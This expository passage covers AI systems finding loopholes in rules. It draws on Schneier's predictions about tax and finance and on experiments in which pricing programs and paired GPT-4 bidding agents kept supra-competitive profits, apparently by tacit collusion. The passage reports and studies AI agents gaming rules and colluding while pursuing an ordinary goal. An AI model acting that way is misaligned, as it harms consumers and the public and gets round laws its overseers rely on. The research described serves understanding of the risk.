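In 2021 Schneier predicted that AI systems would find loopholes in many kinds of rules. He imagined giving a system all the world's laws and financial data and the goal of "maximum profit", and guessed that this was not far off. He said that to find loopholes, a system would need rules in a form that a computer can process, an explicit goal, and feedback on how well it is doing. He thought tax and finance were the most likely areas because they are well specified and largely digital.

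Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* describes two ways an AI system might come to exploit a loophole. Somebody might tell it to look for loopholes, or it might exploit one while pursuing an ordinary goal, without anyone intending or noticing it. The pricing programs are closer to the second case. They had a clear goal and immediate feedback. They had no information about competition law, so they were not searching it for gaps when they reached high prices in a way it happens not to cover.

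Experiments have produced similar results in settings closer to finance. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Winston Dou and colleagues, in which speculators who used Q-learning programs sustained profits above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. Full competition would drive the bids up to that value and leave no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, while those told that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

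In mid-2024, Schneier was still predicting that AI systems would find tax loopholes. He told Berghel, in *Bruce Schneier on AI Security (Interview)*, that developers were already training AI systems to find vulnerabilities in computer code, and that tax loopholes were a straightforward extension. Feedback may be harder to get for tax, because a pricing program receives its profit figure after every round, whereas a court may take years to rule on a new tax scheme. Schneier also expects legislators to use the same systems to find loopholes in bills before passing them. Laws already in force would remain exposed, and he doubts that governments can fix them as fast as AI systems could find the loopholes.
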